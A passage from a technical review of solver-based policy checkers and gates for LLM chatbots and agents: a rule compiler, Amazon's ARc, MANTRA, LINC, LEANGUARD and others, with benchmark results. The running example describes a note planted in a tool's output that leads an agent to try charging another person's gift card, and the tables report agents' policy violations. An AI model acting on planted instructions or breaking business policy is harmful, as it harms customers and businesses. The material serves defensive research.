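A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the condition holds. The other type, a "precondition", blocks them until the condition holds. If a fact is missing, a forbidden rule lets the command through, as with the shop's fraud warning, but a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore tends to use preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

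Some of the work remains manual. For each business, a person prepares a vocabulary of conditions, such as cabin_is_basic_economy, and a small program to evaluate each one. The three τ²-bench businesses have 34 conditions in total. The vocabulary comes with two tables. One lists the tools that can satisfy or clear each condition, and the other lists the details of a command that each condition uses. The compiler connects the policy's sentences to this vocabulary and to the right tools.

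It does so in four passes. PARSE, an ordinary program, splits the policy into clauses and records the section each came from. The basic economy sentence becomes one clause.

EXTRACT is the only pass that uses a language model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that runs on the company's own machines. The model may only propose rules of the form "block when" followed by a condition from the vocabulary, and a program works out the rule's type from that condition. An earlier version let the model phrase rules freely, and some of those rules blocked exactly what the policy allowed. For the example sentence, the model picks the condition cabin_is_basic_economy and the tool for changing a reservation's flights. The model's output varies, so the compiler runs the model five times.

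RESOLVE checks every proposed rule against the vocabulary, its tables and the list of tools, without a language model or solver. In the example, it confirms that the condition and the tool exist and that the tool's command includes the reservation number, which the condition needs. It also checks that the rule does not block a tool needed to clear its own condition and that no other rule for the same tool contradicts it. A vote then drops proposals that did not appear in a majority of the five runs, and the compiler merges duplicates.

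MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, along with a report of every repair and rejection. When the agent later tries to change the flights on a basic economy booking, the gate reads the cabin from the booking system's records and returns an error containing the rule's name and source sentence. The agent can then offer the customer something else.

Other sentences need more rearranging. The airline policy lists the grounds on which a customer can cancel, such as a booking made in the last 24 hours. The compiled rule forbids cancellation when none of them applies, which treats the list as complete. AutoCedar presents the same choice to its reviewer.

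### Three faulty rules

The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and zip code. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule also blocked the two tools that look customers up, so the agent could never use any tool. RESOLVE detected this circular dependency because its table lists those two tools as the way to satisfy the condition, and it removed them from the rule.

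In the airline policy, the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before it changes the booking database. The model also applied this requirement to eight tools that only look up or calculate something, so the agent would have needed a customer's approval just to check a flight's status. RESOLVE limited the rule to tools that change data.

A different problem arose with a telecom policy that requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. In a trial compilation, the resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they make sense. The rule used a real condition and real tools, so it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that ran without a gate. In conversations that ended with the task solved, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment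 requests. The same condition also guarded the tool for reactivating a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The fix was therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the reactivation tool.

The final compilations began with 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer:

| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
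| Proposed in five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Blocked a tool needed to satisfy the rule itself | 0 | 4 |
| Demanded confirmation for lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Read a detail that the tool's command does not contain | 8 | 1 |
| Used a condition that no tool in the business can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applied to all tools with no way to narrow the rule | 11 | 2 |
| **Structurally defective in total** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
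| Proposed in too few runs | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| **Enforced** | **10** | **5** |

Most of the drop from 79 to 10 and from 53 to 5 comes from merging duplicates, since five runs tend to produce the same rule several times. The rows do not add up to the totals because the compiler repaired some defective candidates and kept them.

Yu and colleagues tested what the structural checks contribute by running the compiler on a new set of candidates with all checks switched off. Of the rules it produced, 8 of the 14 for the airline and 3 of the 5 for retail could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could be used, but none of those tools can authenticate anyone, so the gate would have refused every command.

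### Fewer violations, and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues then ran the same agent with and without the compiled gates and counted violations among *state-changing calls*, the commands that alter the database. They identified violations using separate hand-written sets of 16 airline and 11 retail rules, because using the enforced rules would have been circular.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
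|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Tasks solved on a single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

With the gate, which refused 226 attempts, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but its overall success did not fall. A forbidden cancellation spoils the final database, so refusing it gives the agent another chance to solve the task. The improvement on single attempts could be due to chance, but the improvements in pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4 were statistically significant. For retail, the gate barely reduced the number of changes, and the difference in solved tasks was not significant.

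Under the same ten rules, a second agent, built on Meta's Llama 3.3, improved its single-attempt success rate from 22.8% to 46.8%, while its state-changing calls fell from 413 to 28 across 250 runs. About 117 runs succeeded, so at least 89 of them changed nothing. Many airline tasks evidently count as successes when the agent leaves the database alone, which helps explain why a strict gate improves the airline results. A business whose customers mostly ask for permitted changes might see less improvement.

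The baseline also depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The strict reading requires a separate "yes" for every change, while a looser reading lets one "yes" cover all the changes the agent announced together. The looser reading lowers the airline violation rate without the gate from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with the gate stays at 2.6%. For retail, the rates become 13.6% without the gate and 5.3% with it. The gate still cuts airline violations 14-fold, compared with 26-fold under the strict reading.

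An audit of the hand-written rules changed the figures too. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge 160 state-changing calls and examined the cases where its verdict differed from that of the rules. In 30 of these the model had got recorded facts wrong, and another 43 depended on how the policy was interpreted. But 3 were retail violations that the hand-written rules had missed. Adding two rules to catch such violations raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to the 6.9% in the table. The gate had been letting those violations through because the compiled set has no rule for either of the policy clauses that the new rules check.

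Other gaps may remain, because the compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. If both the compiled and the hand-written rules omit a clause, the gate does not enforce it and violations of it are not counted.

On the airline tasks, the compiled rules did at least as well as hand-written ones. The agent solved 42.8% of tasks on a single attempt with the 16 hand-written rules in the gate, 47.6% with the compiled set, and 46.4% with a set that a larger commercial model had compiled for about a dollar. With only 50 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference between any two sets. Automatic compilation looks like a reasonable substitute for hand encoding here, as long as someone has already built a good vocabulary.

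### What the checks can and cannot detect

Structural checks like those in RESOLVE find rules that cannot work. They are fast and need no test data, but they examine rules mostly one at a time. Two rules can each pass and still block each other if each restricts the tool that would satisfy the other. The checks also don't compare rules with the policy text, so a rule that works but misstates the policy will pass.

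Replay finds rules that clash with normal business, such as the telecom rule. It needs recordings of successful conversations that use the relevant tool, and one airline tool never appeared in any. It also needs a threshold, because the recorded agent sometimes broke the policy and solved the task anyway. Yu and colleagues flag a rule if it would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. A rule that is wrong only in one kind of case will usually stay below that threshold. Replay also misses rules that are too permissive, because they cause no refusals.

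A solver can compare two separate translations of the same text. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build compliance tests for agents from procedural manuals. A language model writes a list of checks for a given task, such as which tools the agent must use and in what order. Separately, it writes a model of the procedure, with the conditions that must hold before each tool can run and the changes that follow. The solver then looks for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls on which the two differ.

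One of their manuals covers hardware purchases. An employee requests a monitor that is in stock, and the agent should check the inventory and then assign a warehouse worker to fetch it. The first version of the checks required both steps but not their order. The solver found this sequence:

```
1. assign_warehouse_picker
2. check_inventory
```

One sequence satisfies the checks but violates the procedure model, which allows the assignment only after an inventory check. The system added the missing ordering requirement and ran the solver again. It also searches for sequences that the procedure model allows but only one check rejects, since that check may be too strict.

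After a disagreement, an LLM judge decides which translation to correct. Anand and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of corrections. The final collection includes 285 of the 703 test cases generated in six domains. Most of the others had unresolved conflicts, which the system leaves for human review.

Agreement between the translations is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share a mistake. The same language model wrote both, but Anand and colleagues inspected the accepted cases and found no error that appeared in both. They do not claim to certify that the tests match the original manual.

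The compiled and hand-written versions of the basic economy rule share a mistake. Another clause of the airline policy lets basic economy customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but both versions refuse these upgrades because they completely block the tool that changes a reservation's flights and cabin. The compiled rule passed every structural check, and replay did not flag it. When Yu and colleagues compared the two rule sets on recorded airline conversations, the hand-written set agreed with all 228 of the compiled set's refusals.

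They found the fault by giving an LLM judge the full policy and the conversation behind each refusal in the successful recordings. This check identified four false refusals of cabin upgrades. The judge marked three of them as wrong, but in the fourth it misinterpreted the basic economy sentence in the same way as the encoded rules.

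## How does a reasoner check what a language model says?

A chatbot answers in prose, so a language model has to translate each new answer, such as "Yes, you can get a refund", into logic before a reasoner can check it. An agent's command doesn't need this step because it reaches a gate as structured data, with a tool name and details that a reasoner can use directly.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had a language model translate logic puzzles into formal logic, ran one of four solvers on the result and turned the solver's output back into English. If the solver reported an error, the model received the error message and tried again. This helps with malformed logic but misses well-formed mistranslations, because they run without error.

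*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten translations of each puzzle into logic, ran a theorem prover on each and took the most common result. With GPT-4, LINC solved 98.3% of a set of computer-generated puzzles. It solved 72.5% of a set that experts had written in more natural English, about the same as GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a prover. Some failures occurred because the puzzles left obvious facts unstated. In one puzzle, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the formulas did not include the fact that Harry is a person.

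Both systems translate the rules and the question together, so nobody can review the rules beforehand. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) service encodes the written policy once, then translates only the conversation.

### Encoding the policy once

An and colleagues call ARc's encoded rules and their vocabulary a *policy model*. Each variable in the vocabulary has a type, such as number or true/false, and an English description. A language model writes variables and rules for each section of the document. It often writes different variables for the same thing in different sections, so a program compares the descriptions and merges variables with similar meanings. A 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

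People can then review the result. ARc displays each rule in English built from fixed templates such as "if ... then ...", because a language model's paraphrase could introduce new errors. The solver can also generate test cases from the rules, and the reviewer decides whether each situation should be possible.

### Three translations of one answer

ARc turns a question and its answer into premises P, which describe the case, and a conclusion C, which the answer asserts. The sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes:

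```
P:  totalAdmissionFund >= 50
C:  isEntryAllowed
```

In ARc, three language models translate the same text into logical formulas, and an SMT solver compares the formulas. For each pair of a premise P and a conclusion C, the solver checks which of the three translations entail "if P, then C" without making P impossible. The pair's confidence score is the share of translations that do. LINC instead votes on the prover's results, so two different mistranslations count as agreement if both happen to give "true".

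Suppose a chatbot tells a senior with a small budget that she cannot enter, and one of the three models translating this answer leaves out her age. Its translation means "nobody with this budget can enter", which entails the narrower claim that no senior with this budget can enter. The narrower claim therefore follows from all three translations and scores 3/3, while the broad claim follows from only one and scores 1/3.

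By default, ARc requires a score of 3/3. If the score is lower, it returns "TranslationAmbiguous" with two competing translations and a situation in which one is true and the other false. An application can use these to ask the customer what she meant. If the policy model has no variables for some of the text, ARc returns "NoTranslations" with those passages. If the text exceeds ARc's size limits, it returns "TooComplex".

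### The conditions for each verdict

For a translation that passes these tests, the solver checks four conditions in order, and the first that holds determines the verdict:

```
Impossible    the rules entail not P
Invalid       the rules and P together entail not C
Valid         the rules and P together entail C
Satisfiable   the rules and P entail neither C nor not C
```

ARc checks for Impossible first because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. For Impossible, Invalid and Valid, it also returns the rules behind the verdict, so someone can check the proof with another program. For Satisfiable, it returns two scenarios, one in which the answer is true and one in which it is false.

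According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, ARc only reports its findings and does not block answers itself. It leaves the customer's own software to show the answer, rewrite it or ask a question.

### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the process with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the final admission fee in credits, each worth $1 at the entrance. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five, but using them caps a visitor's discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

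A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." The three translations agree that P is "senior, low season, $35.40 available" and C is "entry not allowed". Here is what she would pay:

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
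| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits and $23.125 in cash, or $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

Without credits she is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the most the rules allow her to use, she can enter with 6 cents to spare. The premises do not specify how she will pay, so the verdict is Satisfiable. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the answer valid. They calculated the $35.75 correctly but dismissed credits because of the smaller discount, without working out the price with credits.

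The verdict also depends on what "the final expense" means in the encoded rules. In ARc's rules, the tax applies to the money the visitor actually spends. If the park meant to tax the full admission fee of $38.125, the total with credits would be about $35.94, and the chatbot's "No" would be correct. The solver's arithmetic is right under either reading, and only the park can say which one it intended.

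### What the benchmark measured

An and colleagues built ConditionalQA-logic to measure how often such verdicts are right. The test has 563 questions with answers, of which 377 are correct and 186 faulty. It extends an existing collection about 59 documents, in which many answers are correct only under stated conditions. They made most of the faulty answers mechanically, for example by deleting a necessary condition or reversing the claim. They ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, and counted only a "Valid" verdict as approval. Nobody had reviewed the encoded rules beforehand.

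Soundness in the table is again An and colleagues' own measure, based on false approvals as a share of *all* decisions. The false-positive rate is the share of faulty answers that were approved, precision is the share of approvals that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that were approved.

| Method | Soundness | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
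| ARc, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| ARc, two of three must agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% |
| ARc, single translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% |
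| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 5.9% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 43.5% |

LINC wrongly approved only one answer, but it approved just 76 in total and failed to produce usable logic in 696 of the 1,689 runs. Logic-LM failed in 1,149 runs and ARc in five, so encoding the policy separately made the method far more reliable on long documents.

Soundness in this sense is a weak measure of a checker. A program that approved everything would score 67% here, because two thirds of the answers were correct. If the chatbot were wrong 1% of the time, the same program would score 99%.

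Precision is more informative for someone reading an approved answer. About one in eighteen of ARc's approvals was faulty, compared with about one in thirteen for the panel of LLM judges. With so few false approvals, this difference could be due to chance. ARc approved 179 answers, while the panel approved 396. If ARc had also approved 396 at the same error rate, about 22 would have been faulty, so more than half of its lead in false approvals comes from approving fewer answers.

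The figure of one in eighteen also depends on the share of faulty answers in the test, which was a third. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and ARc's other rates stayed the same, about one approval in 160 would be wrong.

Requiring three translations to agree cut ARc's false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. The encoded rules were also useful without the solver. In a separate run, giving the panel of judges the encoded rules instead of the source document cut its false approvals from 26 to 18, although its recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%.

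An and colleagues first posted their paper in November 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest single judge in the table. Newer models would probably judge better, but they might also translate better for ARc, so the comparison could shift either way.

### "Up to 99% verification accuracy"

Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%, much higher than 42.4%. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), describes no test behind the figure. In another launch announcement, AWS promised the same accuracy "at detecting correct responses from LLMs", and it repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

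On ConditionalQA-logic, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses. A program that approved every answer would have been 67% accurate. The published figure closest to the advertised one is 99.4% soundness, which measures something else. A more recent AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to "unambiguous translations". This is fairer, but customers cannot know in advance how many of their chatbot's answers will translate unambiguously.

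An and colleagues defend the low recall as a deliberate choice. ARc's customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and they want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. Wrongly telling a borrower that she qualifies for 0% interest causes real harm, but an answer that ARc does not approve can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff. An and colleagues therefore regard low recall as "more deferrals, not more failures". They acknowledge that a checker can score better on their soundness measure by withholding approval, and report recall for that reason.

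The argument is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, but only if deferred answers take little work to handle. In the test, ARc approved about one answer in ten, and staff could not realistically handle the rest. ARc's practical value depends on better encoded rules and on revising answers automatically.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

Checks improve when the rules are encoded better. In a case study on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, An and colleagues compared an automatic encoding with one that people had vetted and corrected. Vetting took several person-hours. It raised recall from 25% to 45.5% (from 11 to 20 of 44 correct answers) and eliminated both false approvals. The test had only 62 items, and about two-thirds of them had been used in the vetting, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller.

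One correction concerned a customer who asked for a refund after the airline had denied her boarding. The chatbot correctly said that she was eligible, but ARc returned "Impossible" because of two rules, shown here in a simplified notation:

```
flight_operated and not travelled   implies   not refund_eligible
reason = denied_boarding            implies   refund_eligible
```

The first rule comes from a broad statement near the start of the policy, and the second from a later list of exceptions. Her flight operated, she did not travel, and the reason was denied boarding, so the rules gave opposite conclusions. Since SMT cannot rank one rule above another, someone has to add "and reason is not denied_boarding" to the first rule. The "Impossible" verdict at least showed which two rules conflicted.

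Other problems came from the policy itself. It offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who waited and then took the flight also qualifies. A reviewer can choose an interpretation, but only the airline can confirm that it is correct.

### Revising rejected answers

To test automatic revision, An and colleagues gave each rejected answer back to a language model along with ARc's findings. They used human-vetted policies from six businesses. After three rounds of revision, the share of answers that ARc judged Valid had risen from 9% to 46%.

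How often revisions succeeded depended on the original verdict. Within five rounds, ARc accepted 83.3% of answers that started as Invalid and 68.8% of those that started as Satisfiable, but only 24.6% of the ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones. Satisfiable answers usually lack a condition, and the two scenarios show which one. An Impossible verdict often results from conflicting rules, which rewording the answer cannot fix.

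Adding a condition can make an answer provable without making it helpful. "If you use no credits, $35.40 is not enough" is Valid under the park's rules, but the visitor still doesn't learn that she can get in.

Revision achieved less on ConditionalQA-logic, with unvetted rules. The share of answers judged Valid rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. These percentages also come from ARc's own verdicts on answers revised to satisfy ARc. The panel of LLM judges rejected about two in five of the final answers that ARc had approved. The panel also rejects many correct answers, so its rejections do not prove that ARc was wrong, but they are a reason for caution about the gains.

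The comparison is cleaner on the fourteen questions that could not be answered from the source documents. After revision, ARc approved an answer to one of them. The panel of judges, which guided its own revisions in the same way, approved answers to nine, and three other methods approved answers to all fourteen.

### When the translations agree on a mistake

ARc accepts a translation if three models agree on it, but the models read the same variable descriptions and can make the same mistake. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of a vaguely described variable, tenureMonths, for which a model may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. Suppose all three models do this and the policy requires more than 12 months of service for parental leave. ARc would then reject the correct answer that an employee with 2 years of service qualifies and approve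 the false answer that she does not, with full confidence in the translation.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, studied how well agreement between two formal versions of a rule indicates a faithful translation. They had a language model translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver checked whether the two formal versions matched, and the system tried to repair mismatches. Rules that still failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed, according to a separate language classifier. Agreement is therefore evidence of a faithful translation. But the same misreading can persist through all three translations, so the researchers treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient.

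A more recent Amazon study, *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), is less favourable to voting. Language models proposed several formulas for each of 20 cloud security requirements, and experts judged which choices were safe. Voting, which picks the formula with the most equivalent versions, was unsafe in 25% of cases.

An alternative relies on the fact that a rule can be safe to enforce without matching the requirement exactly, as long as it is at least as strict. For the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," the candidate rules range from demanding both a security certificate and a signed token to accepting any valid credentials. A solver sorts the candidates by strictness, and the search moves from the strictest acceptable ones to looser ones. At each step, a language model decides whether the additional requests that the looser rule allows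 would still meet the requirement. The search stops when the model decides they would not.

This method was safe in all 20 cases. In a larger set of 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, and there may be more because they inspected only choices an LLM judge had flagged. The 25% shows that the most popular translation can be wrong fairly often, even for short technical requirements. It does not carry over directly to ARc, which requires unanimity by default and translates answers as well as rules.

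AWS has made the encoded rules easier to correct. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two tools that AWS introduced in June 2026. One merges variables that mean the same thing and rewrites unclear variable descriptions, for instance by adding that 2 years means 24 months. The other repairs rules that fail a customer's tests. In AWS's example, a policy approves parental leave for a part-time employee with eight months of service because no rule excludes part-time staff. The tool compares the rules with the source document, tries changes on the saved tests and proposes a new version, which a person accepts or discards.

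These tools should reduce the hours that vetting takes, though Amazon's announcement gives no figures for soundness or recall after refinement. Clearer descriptions will make the translations agree more often, which should allow more approvals. But disagreement is also ARc's main warning of a bad translation. If a new description settles an ambiguity the wrong way, all three models may produce the same wrong translation, and there would be no disagreement to reveal the error.

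### What a Valid verdict leaves out

A Valid verdict covers only what the policy model's variables can express. In an example from the AWS user guide, ARc may judge the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" valid if the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine. ARc takes its premises from the conversation, so if a customer falsely claims to be a senior, its verdict is about what a senior would pay. LEANGUARD, the agent checker, takes its facts from company records instead.

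An and colleagues list further limits. Numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalise without human review, and ambiguous pronouns can lead to wrong translations. The mechanically altered answers in their test may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. It also requires the complete answer, so a chatbot cannot display its reply word by word as it writes. The service works only in English.

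Any solver has trouble with vague and commonsense claims. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026), by four of ARc's developers and a colleague, sends such claims to a panel of LLM judges and uses the solver for logical, mathematical and time-related ones. Each claim scores 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is only possible and 0 if it is contradicted. VERGE averages the scores and subtracts a penalty if they are uneven. It accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.75 and all the claims can be true together. Otherwise, a language model revises the answer.

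VERGE raised the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 14.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 30.5%. VERGE can handle text that ARc would return untranslated, but it can accept an answer even if the solver hasn't proved every claim. For example, an answer with three proved claims and one that is merely possible scores about 0.8 under its formula and passes.

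## How does a reasoner stop an agent's action before it is carried out?

Once an agent cancels the wrong booking, the airline's records have already changed, so a gate has to catch a forbidden command before the tool runs. The tools in τ²-bench's airline tasks carry out well-formed commands even when the written policy forbids them. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed in these tasks, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. LEANGUARD, the checker written in Lean, is a useful example of a gate because Sankar and colleagues describe each step and prove part of the system correct.

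### One command, step by step

In the running example, a shop's customer wants to exchange an item and has to pay a price difference. The agent reads a note planted in a tool's output. According to the note, the customer has already approved the exchange, and the difference should be charged to a gift card. The card belongs to someone else, but the agent believes the note and proposes the exchange.

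The software that runs the agent intercepts the command before it reaches the tool. The agent writes commands in the usual format and does not write any rules, proofs or approval records.

Next, a program called the adapter takes a snapshot of the company's database and works out the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. A journal of earlier events supplies other facts, such as whether the agent has looked up the order. Text in a tool's output never counts as a fact, so the note's claim about approval has no effect.

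LEANGUARD then evaluates the rules. Two requirements fail because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the gift card is not on the account. The agent receives a refusal with the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer.

The customer confirms the command on a separate, trusted screen. The confirmation works only once, for a command with exactly the details the customer saw, and it lapses if the relevant records change before it is used. When the agent issues a corrected command, LEANGUARD allows it.

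LEANGUARD records a reservation in its journal before the tool runs. If the connection then drops and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, the reservation stays in place, so the agent cannot repeat a one-time action by retrying.

### The admission formula

LEANGUARD has three kinds of rules. A *permit* authorises a class of commands, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *prohibition* blocks a command outright. With c for the command, its facts and the journal, the decision D(c) is:

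```
D(c) = allow   ⇔    ⋁ p(c)          some applicable permit p holds
                 ∧  ⋀ r(c)          every applicable requirement r holds
                 ∧  ⋀ ¬f(c)         no applicable prohibition f holds
                 ∧  ErrorFree(c)    nothing failed to evaluate
```

In the example, the permit for exchanges holds, but two requirements fail, and a single failure would have been enough for a refusal. The last line makes missing data a reason to refuse, which covers cases like the fraud database outage.

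The formula denies by default, but how much this protects depends on how broad the permits are. Each of the three τ²-bench policies has a single permit covering all of the agent's tools, one rule about command format, a list of requirements, and no prohibitions. Default denial therefore stops only tools missing from the permit. If the policy's author forgets a requirement for a listed tool, a command that the requirement would have blocked goes through, just as it would in a system that permits by default.

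### What the correctness theorem covers

The theorem states that for every policy and every c, if LEANGUARD returns "allow", then c satisfies the formula under a separate mathematical definition of the rule language. The definition uses temporal logic because some rules refer to earlier events. A bug in the evaluator, such as checking a rule against the wrong event, would have made the proof fail. Lean checks the proofs when the author builds the policy, so LEANGUARD doesn't have to prove anything while a customer waits. A script also rejects any theorem whose proof depends on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

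The theorem proves only that the reasoner is correct. A full guarantee also requires that the adapter supplies true facts, that every command with consequences passes through LEANGUARD, and that the encoded rules match the written policy. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a customer's "yes, go ahead" into a confirmation record.

In the tests, the adapter wrongly stopped 72 commands because of a fault in price precision. These errors were on the safe side, but a similar fault could supply a false fact that lets a command through.

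### Facts from records and facts from conversation

The source of the facts matters in one of the airline tasks, where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues' agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with a gate that read the booking from the database, and in at most one of 16 without the gate. Repeating the rule in the agent's instructions would not have helped, because the agent had the rule but the wrong facts.

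*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes another source, a ledger of everything the agent's tools have successfully returned. A customer's claims cannot change these entries, but an entry can go out of date if the record changes after the lookup.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts from the conversation and checks them with Z3, an SMT solver. For each tool, an expert lists the relevant variables and a condition such as cancel_allowed. When the agent proposes a command, the language model GPT-4o reads the conversation and the command and fills in the variables. Z3 then looks for a situation in which the rules, these values and the condition are all true together. If it finds one, the command runs. Otherwise the gate blocks the command and returns a minimal set of conflicting statements. The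 agent can revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the customer.

This test lets through anything that the rules fail to exclude. An early version of the encoded rules, which Amazon's Automated Reasoning tool had drafted, contained a rule like this:

```
booked_within_24_hours   implies   cancel_allowed
```

The rule implies nothing about a booking made three days ago, so the solver can set cancel_allowed to true without a contradiction. The gate therefore allowed cancellations that the airline forbids. An LLM judge had rated this draft as covering about 95% of the policy. Winston and colleagues corrected such rules by hand after running the benchmark.

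A designer could instead permit the command only if the rules *entail* cancel_allowed. This test would block cancellation of the three-day-old booking even with the incomplete rule, but it would also block valid cancellations if the designer forgot to include the grounds for them.

Winston and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. The gate reduced the share of invalid state-changing commands from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall success rose slightly, and the agent became more consistent. With the gate, its rate of succeeding on all four attempts was 26% lower than its single-attempt success rate, compared with 40% lower without the gate.

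The remaining 29% could come from gaps in the rules or from facts that GPT-4o extracted wrongly, and Winston and colleagues do not separate the two. They also appear to count a change as invalid if the task did not call for it, even if it breaks no rule. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the results for LEANGUARD.

### LEANGUARD on τ²-bench

Sankar and colleagues encoded the airline, retail and telecom policies as 45 rules over the agent's 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no guard, a guard that only reported that the command had not run, and a guard that also listed the failed rules and gave a hint. Each model attempted each task once per condition, for a total of 1,390 episodes per condition.

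| | No guard | Guard, bare refusal | Guard, refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks solved | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Retail tasks solved | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Telecom tasks solved | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| **All tasks solved** | **72.7%** | **68.9%** | **70.9%** |
| Episodes flagged by an LLM judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 commands that broke the encoded rules and changed the database, in 28 of the 1,390 episodes. With LEANGUARD they executed none, because LEANGUARD is designed to run only commands that pass its rules. The 33 is a minimum because Sankar and colleagues found these commands by replaying logs, so they could not check whether the customer had confirmed a change. LEANGUARD stopped 338 unconfirmed changes in the two guarded conditions, so the unguarded agents probably made many more forbidden changes than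 the replay could find.

The loss of 3.8 percentage points with bare refusals is statistically significant, but the loss of 1.8 points when refusals include reasons could be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss is in retail, where an encoded rule lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the written policy. Commands failed this rule 158 times. The guard can also add less in retail because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, the retail tools already reject many forbidden commands.

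The judge's figures are harder to interpret. The judge flagged 182 commands in the two guarded conditions, and LEANGUARD had allowed every one of them:

| Why the judge objected | Commands |
|---|---|
| Doubted the customer's consent, where the encoded rules require confirmation | 71 |
| Lacked records that LEANGUARD could see | 37 |
| Objected to a transfer to a human agent, which no encoded rule covers | 23 |
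| Objected to the order in which the agent handled requests | 23 |
| Doubted consent, where the encoded rules require no confirmation | 18 |
| Other | 10 |

In the 71 disputes over consent, the judge read only the dialogue, while LEANGUARD relied on a recorded confirmation. Either could be wrong, because a language model simulated the confirmation screen. The 23 objections about the order of requests are mistakes, because the written policy does not regulate that order. The policy does restrict transfers, but nobody encoded that restriction, so the transfers point to a gap.

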